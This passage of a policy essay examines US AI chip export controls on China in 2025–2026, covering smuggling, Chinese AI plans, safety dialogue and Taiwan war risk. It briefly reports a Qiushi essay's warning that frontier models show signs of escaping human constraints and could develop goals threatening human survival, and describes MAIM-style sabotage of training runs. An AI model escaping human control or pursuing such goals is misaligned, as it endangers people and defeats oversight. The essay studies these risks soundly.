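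Other gaps in the controls stayed open just as long. Commerce announced the end of Biden's worldwide licensing plan in May 2025 but did not formally repeal or replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Bresnick reports that China's armed forces have sought American chips, probably through third-party distributors. The House committee accused Nvidia of asking for licenses that relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales.

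Leaks of this kind weaken every version of the argument for the controls. Smuggled chips give an army more computing power, so the controls deter it less. A company that can rent restricted chips has less to fear from a ban on buying them. Leaks also undermine attempts at reassurance, because China gets the chips with no reason to thank Washington.

### The rule of November 16, 2026

The rule on overseas data centers was meant to close the rental gap. Besides the limits on computing power and on shipments to five countries, it requires data centers that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies to get a license within 90 days. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. Systems that recommend products or social media posts can qualify for an exemption because Commerce considers them less of a threat.

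Washington issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, but Chinese behavior does not seem to have set the timing.

The rule is a better test than most because the push for it came largely from a scandal in American business and politics. When Washington tightens controls in response to something Beijing has just done, observers can't tell whether Beijing's next move is a response to the controls or a continuation of the earlier quarrel. The scandal was not entirely separate from the quarrel with Beijing, though, because it concerned chips that may have gone to China.

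Beijing's first response was verbal. The Foreign Ministry complained that the rule ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for consultation, Global Times reported. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban lapse, since the suspension was about to expire (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*), but it extended the suspension.

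The summit went ahead. Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, and Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences" (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They made no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). But Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

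A simple spiral would have produced a sharper reaction, and the calm gives the deterrence model some support. However, the rule had done little harm so far. The 90 days run until mid-February 2027, so Chinese companies could keep renting until then, and Beijing could wait to see what it might gain at the next summit. The truce also gave Beijing a reason for restraint that had nothing to do with chips.

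### Illustration: what a threat to stop sales is worth

Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a message to the Chinese Communist Party that America was serious. In the Select Committee on the CCP's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), he said the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". On the same day, however, Trump told reporters that one side in his advisers' dispute over China policy wanted friendship with China and the other a "blowup", and he called both views acceptable, according to AsiaOne.

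Such mixed messages weaken both threats and promises, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose American chips are worth 10 units to Beijing. Washington has a 90% chance of continuing sales if Beijing behaves well, and a 90% chance of stopping them if it behaves badly. Beijing can then expect 9 units from good behavior and 1 from bad, so it loses 8 units by behaving badly.

If Washington often changes its mind and both probabilities fall to 60%, good behavior is worth 6 and bad behavior 4, so the penalty for behaving badly falls to 2. If smuggling and renting also replace half of whatever Washington cuts off, the values rise to 8 and 7, and the penalty falls to 1.

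| | Good behavior | Bad behavior | Cost of behaving badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady policy, no leaks** | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| **Frequent reversals, no leaks** | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Frequent reversals, half the loss replaced** | 8 | 7 | 1 |

At 50%, Beijing has the same chance of getting chips whatever it does, so it loses nothing by defying Washington. A threat can fail in this way even if Washington is willing to cut off sales, because the cutoff also has to depend on Chinese conduct.

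The reversals depended only loosely on Beijing's behavior. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again after Huang lobbied for it, although the decision also came during trade talks. The November rule followed a scandal. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. McGuire called this announcement unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". A Chinese official trying to predict the next change would learn more from this struggle in Washington than from Beijing's own conduct. On November 20 Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries, gave no details, and admitted that he had not briefed his own officials.

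Reversals do less harm to a policy meant only to obstruct China. A Chinese laboratory cannot use a chip that never leaves Taiwan, whatever Beijing thinks of Washington's resolve. But each period of easing lets in chips that a later ban cannot remove, and Chinese companies that have learned to expect bans will stock up while they can, as customers of chip toolmakers did in 2023.

### Why the test is a weak one

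Most of the approved H200s never reached China, so the easing is weak evidence about how China would behave if it had a large and dependable supply, though it is good evidence about whether Beijing wanted American chips on those terms.

The terms were also unattractive. Washington offered an older chip, demanded a share of the revenue, and attached conditions that Beijing could see as spying, all while Congress was trying to stop the sales. A believer in the spiral model could fairly say that nobody has yet tried reassurance. Trade talks were also under way through much of the period, so a concession on chips may have been exchanged for something in another part of the negotiations.

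The loss of overseas rental may provide better evidence in 2027. If Beijing lets its companies buy many more H200s once they can no longer rent chips in Malaysia, its earlier restraint was partly due to having an easy alternative. If it keeps the quota low while its companies run short, it is giving up much more for independence than it had to in 2026. This test depends on Nvidia resuming its shipments, which Washington would have to allow.

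## Have the controls pushed China into a race for advanced AI?

In 2026 Beijing passed up most of the H200s that Washington had approved, whereas a government racing to build superhuman AI before its rival would probably buy every good chip it could get. China's published plans also give little sign of such a race. Their goals since 2017 have been to lead the world in AI and to use it throughout the economy. The chip controls seem to have changed how Beijing pursues those goals more than the goals themselves.

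### What China's plans aim for

Chinese companies and officials compete with Americans in AI. Many people in Washington fear, more specifically, that China wants to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as capable people, and then superintelligence. They think the first country to get there could dominate the others permanently, which they call a decisive strategic advantage.

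The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. In August 2025, almost three years after the first broad chip controls, the State Council published a program called AI Plus. Its targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, AI Plus doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 program for spreading online services through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

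The five-year plan of March 2026 goes slightly further, with a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed to any one approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, because it suggests a tool with many uses.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that AI Plus closely matched how party leaders had imagined the technology six years earlier. If so, China's AI goals did not shift after October 2022, which supports the view that Beijing had already set its course. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led drive for AGI would require.

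Policy on AI's dangers has developed faster. In September 2026 China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect noted in an interview with a Chinese news site that the framework lists people losing control of AI as a risk (Zhang (2026), *Miailhe: What Should We Do If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity?*). But that same month, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing was more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026).

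The chip shortage could also explain why China is not racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, such as its industrial base. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so committing everything to ever-larger models would make little sense. On this account, the controls have helped keep China out of the race, as the deterrence model predicts for a rival that sees the frontier as out of reach. However, China emphasized practical use before the shortage, so the controls probably reinforced a choice Beijing had already made.

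### Could China still be provoked?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence but could be goaded into it. They see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wanted to get there first. But if the idea of a race takes hold, they argue, Beijing may feel compelled to join.

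They fear that a race could end in defeat or war, but they worry most that both countries would lose control of the AI they built. Competitors in a hurry have less time for alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, and more reason to skip precautions. The three recommend that Washington do this research and share it, as it once told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so even enemies should be willing to share. But Zhang warned in his interview with Miailhe that research into how models work may first be used to make them more powerful, in which case sharing it would also help the rival compete.

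Chip controls are only a small part of the argument. Rendall and his co-authors cite Washington's repeated easing of the controls, including the H200 sales, as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. By that standard, the November 2026 rule, issued after their paper, was a step toward a race.

There is evidence that the controls have pushed China into a race. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, described a "model race" that kept escalating and a narrowing gap with the United States. He reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. Superintelligence has also become a respectable subject in China, and the party newspaper People's Daily published a conversation about it in January 2026 (Peng and Zeng, *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence*).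 The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found that Chinese laboratory leaders were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and that the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

Most of this shows commercial competition rather than a state program. Zhou is proud that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish their models' weights, the parameters needed to run them. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it expected a decisive advantage from its best models, but it might if it wanted foreigners to depend on Chinese technology. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

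A secret program is harder to rule out, since it would not appear in published plans. But it would need many chips, so a government hiding one would have had a strong reason to accept the H200s. Beijing may instead expect a long race, in which a secure supply of Chinese chips matters more than a quick gain in computing power. Its conduct in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against a sprint to advanced AI, but weaker evidence against a slower race.

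### Illustration: more reason to race, less ability to do it

Denying China chips can make a race more tempting to Beijing but also harder to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spreading AI through the economy is worth 10 units to Beijing. A sprint to superintelligence would divert chips and money from that work and reduce its value to 4, a loss of 6. If being first proves decisive, China would lose 40 by coming second to the United States.

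A sprint would lower the chance of an American win by 30 percentage points if chips are plentiful, but by only 20 if they are scarce. If Beijing believes with probability p that being first is decisive, a sprint reduces its expected loss by 0.30 × 40 × p, or 12p, with plentiful chips and by 8p with scarce ones. The sprint is worthwhile when this reduction exceeds 6.

| Beijing's belief that being first is decisive | Saving with plentiful chips | Saving with scarce chips |
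|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| **60%** | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| **80%** | 9.6 | 6.4 |

If Beijing's belief is at 40%, it has no reason to sprint, however many chips it has, but at 80% it should sprint even when chips are scarce. Chip denial prevents a race if it leaves the belief at 60%, but starts one if it helps to raise the belief from 40% to 80%.

The middle row also shows how a race might start later. At 60%, only the shortage keeps China from sprinting. If Chinese factories end the shortage in the 2030s and the belief has not faded, the sprint becomes worthwhile, which would mean the past four years of calm were only a delay.

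Washington could try to lower p without selling any chips by ceasing to describe AI as a contest that one country wins forever. Chinese officials might not be persuaded while the controls remained, since they could reasonably take them as evidence that Washington still saw AI that way.

### How the idea of a race changed American policy

A spiral also needs Americans to react to what China does. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines that reaction by tracing how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four drew on that work for the Transformer article, which follows the race argument through advertisements, company submissions and testimony to Congress.

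China's 2017 plan alarmed American technology and defense circles. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The first broad chip controls followed in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

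After the release of ChatGPT, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would keep the advantage. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a matching strategy in which democracies would block their rivals' access to chips, use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that stopped competing. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, quotes the passage as an example of the thinking behind the controls. Both essays are public, and a Chinese official who read the passage could reasonably find it threatening.

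Trump's officials still described AI as a race, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the claim that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But several of them doubted that AGI was near, so they measured victory by how much of the world ran on American technology, which became an argument for selling chips to China. Companies disagreed too. Anthropic used the idea of a race to argue for tighter controls, while Nvidia argued that America would win by sharing its technology. The idea of a race therefore does not by itself explain why the United States denied chips to China.

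People have used the argument about a race with China more consistently to oppose regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact it. Abiri replies that moving faster gives a country only a brief lead, since the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up safety rules for speed, but a weaker one against chip controls, because a rival can imitate a model much faster than it can build a chip factory.

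Chinese advances gave Americans new arguments, but they did not always cause the policies that followed. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right, although Trump had promised it during his campaign. Lobbying records are similarly weak evidence of cause. They show who used an argument and who gained from it, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms. But the records cannot show what officials would have done without that argument. China was making real progress, so the government might have responded even without lobbying.

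There is much less evidence of the effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A spiral would work this way, with American rhetoric weakening those in Beijing who favor caution, but this is one conversation. The State Council published AI Plus a month later and did not respond with a race of its own. It had probably drafted most of the text before the Action Plan came out, so this is only weak evidence that the Action Plan had no effect.

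### Have the controls blocked cooperation on safety?

Triolo makes the strongest case that the controls have pushed China into a race. He wrote in The Cairo Review that American policy had blocked progress on international AI safety rules, and would keep doing so, because no such rules can work without China. He added that Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organizations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. Chinese researchers came to a safety meeting in Singapore in 2025, but none of the leading Chinese AI companies did.

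The diplomatic record is better than his argument implies. The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a year and a half after the chip controls began. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington issued its next major chip controls 16 days later, so it was evidently preparing them while the two leaders talked.

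Talks resumed in 2026 under Trump. In September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). State media were encouraging, and Global Times ran a commentary that month titled *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct line so that either could quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident (Sputnik, *US Treasury Secretary: US and China Begin New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

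The new limits on overseas data centers, issued on November 16, did not stop Trump and Xi from reaching their understanding about military AI three days later. Bessent summarized it as a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. AsiaOne reported that in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs points out that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

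Chip denial has not prevented talks or joint statements, but it may still prevent deeper agreements. The commitments so far have required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine start a war. A limit on training powerful models would be much more demanding, because each side would have to show the other what chips it had and how it used them. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips has a reason to refuse, and Beijing has a reason to hide its shortages from a government that is trying to make them worse.

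Triolo suggested easing controls on chips for running finished models, as a way to build trust. Washington allowed sales of one such chip, the H20, in July 2025, and Beijing responded by summoning Nvidia over suspected backdoors. The sales didn't fully match Triolo's suggestion because Washington did not tie them to safety talks, but Beijing's response suggests that allowing chip sales alone would not bring much cooperation.

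The link to trade may endanger the dialogue more than the chip rules do. Both governments run the dialogue through the officials who negotiate tariffs and minerals. That helped it start during a truce, but it could also collapse if the truce ends.

### A warning about human survival

On the same day as the November chip rule, the party's theory journal Qiushi published *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's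 view and not a change of policy.

The essay calls for firm safety limits and for keeping AI under human control, but not for slowing down, and it supports leaving industry room to experiment. It turns to geopolitics only after listing other obstacles to cooperation: slow negotiations, too many overlapping forums and rules that countries interpret differently. It then blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of unilateral export controls, which it says have eroded trust among the great powers and stalled work on military AI, the sharing of open technology and joint assessments of risk.

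That is a direct Chinese statement of the claim that denial blocks cooperation, and Beijing has an interest in making it because it wants the controls removed. Three days after the essay appeared, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI, one of the areas the essay describes as stalled. Even by the essay's account, removing the controls would leave most of the obstacles to cooperation in place.

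China has meanwhile built its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI body in July 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan presents it as a response to the needs of poorer countries, most of which have little part in developing AI or writing its rules, and criticizes small groups that bypass the United Nations. Bessent had written earlier that year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. The two governments would probably compete over who writes the rules even if Nvidia could sell China any of its chips.

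One reason to think China is not racing is that its official texts rarely treated superintelligence as real, and the essay weakens that reason. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to cooperate on controlling it, but also more reason to fear coming second. If that fear prevailed in Beijing, the early signs would probably be orders to stop publishing model weights and to pool companies' chips under state direction.

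## Have the controls made war more or less likely?

China has not attacked Taiwan since October 2022, and there is little evidence that the chip controls have raised or lowered the risk of an attack so far. The arguments about their later effects are more serious. Supporters of the controls expect a Chinese military short of computing power to be less confident of taking the island. Critics reply that a China without the best chips has less to lose from a war and might choose to fight before it falls too far behind. A war would most likely be over Taiwan because Beijing claims the island and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Some strategists also expect governments to threaten each other's AI data centers.

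### Is the Chinese military short of chips?

Denying China chips can discourage an attack on Taiwan only if it leaves the country's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), short of chips or good AI and less likely to win. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, concluded that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut the PLA off. The study analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Military buyers turned to shell firms and rented computing, and the records often described Chinese servers containing American chips as "domestic." According to The Wire China, military units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Some requests may predate the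 October 2022 rules, so the count probably overstates how often buyers defied them.

Requests for chips also don't prove delivery, and the quantities are small. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite a military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for electromagnetic and infrared modeling with two Chinese language models. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia dismissed the amounts in such records as tiny, since advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips.

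Nvidia's comparison fits the training of a leading model, but running a finished one takes far fewer chips. The larger of the laboratory's two models has about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80. Two chips can therefore hold the model, and sixteen could run up to eight copies. No export control is likely to stop every shipment of that size.

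The controls have a better chance of weakening the military indirectly, by holding back the companies whose models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick found that the military had requested DeepSeek models to analyze flight paths, command groups of drones and support "psychological attack" systems. DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, so a chip shortage there could eventually leave the PLA with worse software. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, and the military needs only one Chinese company to train a good model. Chinese laboratories have also reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones. Chip controls do not prevent this technique, called distillation. Judging by Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best models available to the PLA are probably not far behind American ones.

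### How much would better AI help in a war?

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals and control more than 80 aircraft at once. It also wanted systems to help commanders make decisions, partly because it doubts its officers' judgment.

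Only some military uses of AI need advanced chips. Bresnick says that large language models, decision support and combining data from many sensors need them, but that several uses of computer vision do not. A drone that recognizes a ship from a photograph may therefore work on hardware that China already makes. He thinks stricter controls would hurt China's military without crippling all of its AI plans, and advises the Pentagon to treat them as a way to gain time.

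Most of the projects in the 2023–24 requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests show what the PLA wanted to try, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the resulting systems worked or whether anyone adopted them.

They also warn that commanders who rely too heavily on decision software could misjudge a crisis and escalate it. A chip shortage might reduce that danger by making such systems rarer, or increase it if officers trust a system that runs on a weaker model. Better software would not give China more landing ships or make it easier to supply troops across the Taiwan Strait. None of these studies estimates how much a chip shortage would lower China's chance of winning.

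### What American intelligence agencies expect

Many predictions of a Chinese attack on Taiwan have centered on 2027, the centenary of the PLA. Fox News traces the idea of a narrowing window to a 2021 warning by the top American commander in the region, before the broad chip controls. In late 2025 the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a war for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters (2026). In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that China did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. Both judgments can be true, because China could be building the ability to invade without planning to use it.

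The March judgment does not prove that the controls succeeded. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version did not explain the agencies' reasoning. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to the agencies, Chinese officials saw a landing on Taiwan as "extremely challenging", with a high risk of failure. But those officials had reason to think this long before 2022. The agencies expected Beijing to weigh its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the likelihood of American intervention, and did not list access to chips as a separate factor.

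The judgment may also be too optimistic. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated China's Taiwan strategy. The agencies published their assessment while Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone toward Beijing, which may have affected its wording.

### Fighting before it is too late

The most serious argument that chip denial could cause a war comes from the political scientist Dale Copeland. According to his trade expectations theory, trade makes a country richer and eventually stronger, but also leaves it exposed to anyone who can cut off its supplies. A country that expects trade to continue accepts this exposure and has good reason to behave cautiously. If its leaders come to expect a cutoff, they also expect its economic and military power to decline, and they may decide to fight a preventive war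 before that happens.

Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, gives Japan as the main example. From about 1880 to 1930, its leaders let the country grow dependent on foreign markets and raw materials. In the 1930s, France, Britain and the United States retreated into more closed trading areas. Japan responded by extending its control over its neighbors, which made it look more aggressive and gave Britain and the United States new reasons to restrict its supplies. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt cut off American oil. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in reserve. That December, it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

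A supporter of the deterrence model can read the same history differently. Japan had been fighting a war of conquest in China since 1937, partly with American oil, and continued sales might have helped it conquer more territory. The embargo was a late response to aggression that had other causes. Copeland's theory explains the timing of Japan's attack on the United States better than it explains why Japan wanted an empire.

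Copeland applied the theory to Taiwan in August 2022. At the time, China relied on the island for more than 90% of its high-tech chips. He warned that if Chinese officials suspected that Washington might cut off this supply, they might take Taiwan at once to avoid long-term economic decline. In June, a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should seize the island's chip factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised the Biden administration to promise Beijing continued access to Taiwanese chips, though not necessarily to the Dutch machines needed to make them.

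Six weeks later, Washington restricted the most powerful AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. China has not attacked in the four years since. This counts somewhat against the theory, but Washington did not do everything Copeland warned about. Chinese companies could still buy most other kinds of Taiwanese chips, so Beijing had little reason to expect its whole electronics industry to collapse.

### Where the comparison with oil holds and where it fails

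The situation resembles 1941 in some respects. The United States again controls a rival's access to something its economy and military both need. Beijing can't be sure that a limited cutoff will stay limited, and the factories that make the restricted chips are nearby, in Taiwan.

The most important difference is that delay hurt Japan more than it hurts China. Japan burned oil every day and had no prospect of producing much at home, so each month of delay left its navy weaker. China can use a chip for years, and its factories make more of them each year. Their output is still small compared with Nvidia's, but as long as it grows, Beijing has a reason to wait. A shortage of AI chips is also less urgent for a military than a shortage of fuel, because ships can still sail without large language models.

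A calculation with invented numbers shows why Beijing's choice between attacking Taiwan and waiting depends on its confidence in its own chip factories. Suppose victory over Taiwan is worth 10 units to Beijing and defeat −10. With a 45% chance of winning, an attack now is worth −1. If Beijing waits and its chip industry succeeds, peace is worth 1. If the industry fails, China becomes so weak that it must accept terms worth −4. If the controls also hold back China's military, reducing its chance of winning to 35%, an attack is worth −3.

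| Beijing's confidence that its chip industry will succeed | Value of waiting | Attack with a 45% chance of winning | Attack with a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| **40%** | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| **10%** | −3.5 | −1 | −3 |

At 80% confidence, Beijing waits in either case. If tighter controls cut its confidence to 40% but leave its military as strong as before, it attacks, although it will probably lose. If they also reduce its chance of winning to 35%, it waits. At 10% confidence, it attacks even with a 35% chance of winning.

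In Copeland's theory, chip denial would therefore be most dangerous if it achieved its most ambitious goal, convincing Beijing that it can't catch up. By the same logic, the growth of Huawei and SMIC, which critics cite as proof that the controls backfired, gives Beijing a reason to keep the peace. A stronger Chinese chip industry could still make war more attractive later, by strengthening the military and reducing what China would lose in a war.

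### Do Taiwan's factories protect it?

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the suppliers behind TSMC protect Taiwan. The more common explanation, known as the "silicon shield", is that China and the United States both depend too heavily on TSMC's factories to risk losing them. But an army that captured TSMC would still need ASML's lithography machines, American design software, German optics and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

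This convincingly answers the fear that China would invade to run the factories, but it is less convincing about an attack meant to deny them to others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West depends on Taiwan while China has invested heavily in factories at home. If so, destroying Taiwan's factories could serve Beijing almost as well as capturing them.

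Pham and Scholten also believe that chip denial weakens the protection, because each peacetime restriction leaves China with less to lose in a war. American subsidies for factories at home weaken it too, because Washington has less reason to defend Taiwan if it can get its chips elsewhere. Each government makes peace less secure by protecting itself from a cutoff, much as in a security dilemma over weapons.

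Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with end dates and clear conditions for removal. Such terms would also give Beijing an incentive to comply, which the present controls mostly fail to do. But they concede that their advice depends on the risk of war being spread over many years. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years might reasonably put the US technological lead first.

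China's conduct in August 2022 gives their argument some support. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing held large military exercises and launched missiles over the island. Yet its economic penalties fell largely on Taiwanese farm products, and Copeland notes that it carefully avoided restricting chips. Beijing was protecting a supply it needed, but it might still put unification ahead of chips if it believed it was about to lose Taiwan for good. A war would probably also bring sanctions like those on Russia, which Copeland thinks would devastate China's economy. The AI chips that China no longer receives are a small loss by comparison, so the controls have probably weakened its restraint only a little.

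### What Chinese exercises responded to

Events other than new chip rules triggered the main military exercises that Beijing announced from 2022 to 2025. If the controls were pushing China toward war, one might expect military pressure on Taiwan to follow new rules.

| Exercise | What came before it |
|---|---|
| **August 2022** | Pelosi visited Taiwan |
| **April 2023** | Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, in California |
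| **May 2024** | Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president |
| **October 2024** | Lai gave a National Day speech |
| **April 2025** | Lai had called China a "foreign hostile force" |
| **December 2025** | Washington announced a very large arms sale to Taiwan |

The first exercise took place two months before the October 2022 controls. The last began three weeks after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, so easing the controls did not prevent it. A large naval deployment in December 2024, which Beijing never announced, did come about a week after a chip rule. But Lai had also just returned from a Pacific trip with stops in Hawaii and Guam, and that trip is the more likely reason for the deployment.

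Beijing reacts quickly to anything that seems to give Taiwan the standing of a separate country, but it has answered chip rules with economic measures such as mineral controls. The argument in Foreign Affairs that a cornered China may look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait is therefore still a forecast. However, the exercises are weak evidence for or against Copeland's theory, which concerns what leaders expect over many years. A government planning a preventive war might even keep quiet to preserve surprise.

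### Deterrence by sabotage

A war over AI might also start with an attack on the computers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Once every government understands this, none should dare to race for sole possession. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

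The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly hack the data center or its power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers could not easily protect themselves, since an underground data center might take three to five times as long to build. They propose that governments make the steps clear in advance, place data centers far from cities and allow inspections, to keep a clash from growing into a wider war.

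Their plan does include chip controls, but mainly against terrorists and small pariah states. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and hope China would guard its own chips the same way. They do not ask Washington to share chips equally, and want the United States to make more of them at home.

Still, their reasoning raises a problem for a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. They write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." Chip denial is meant to create such a disadvantage, so it gives China more reason to attack American data centers. It does much less to reduce China's ability to attack them, because cyberattacks and missile strikes do not require hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

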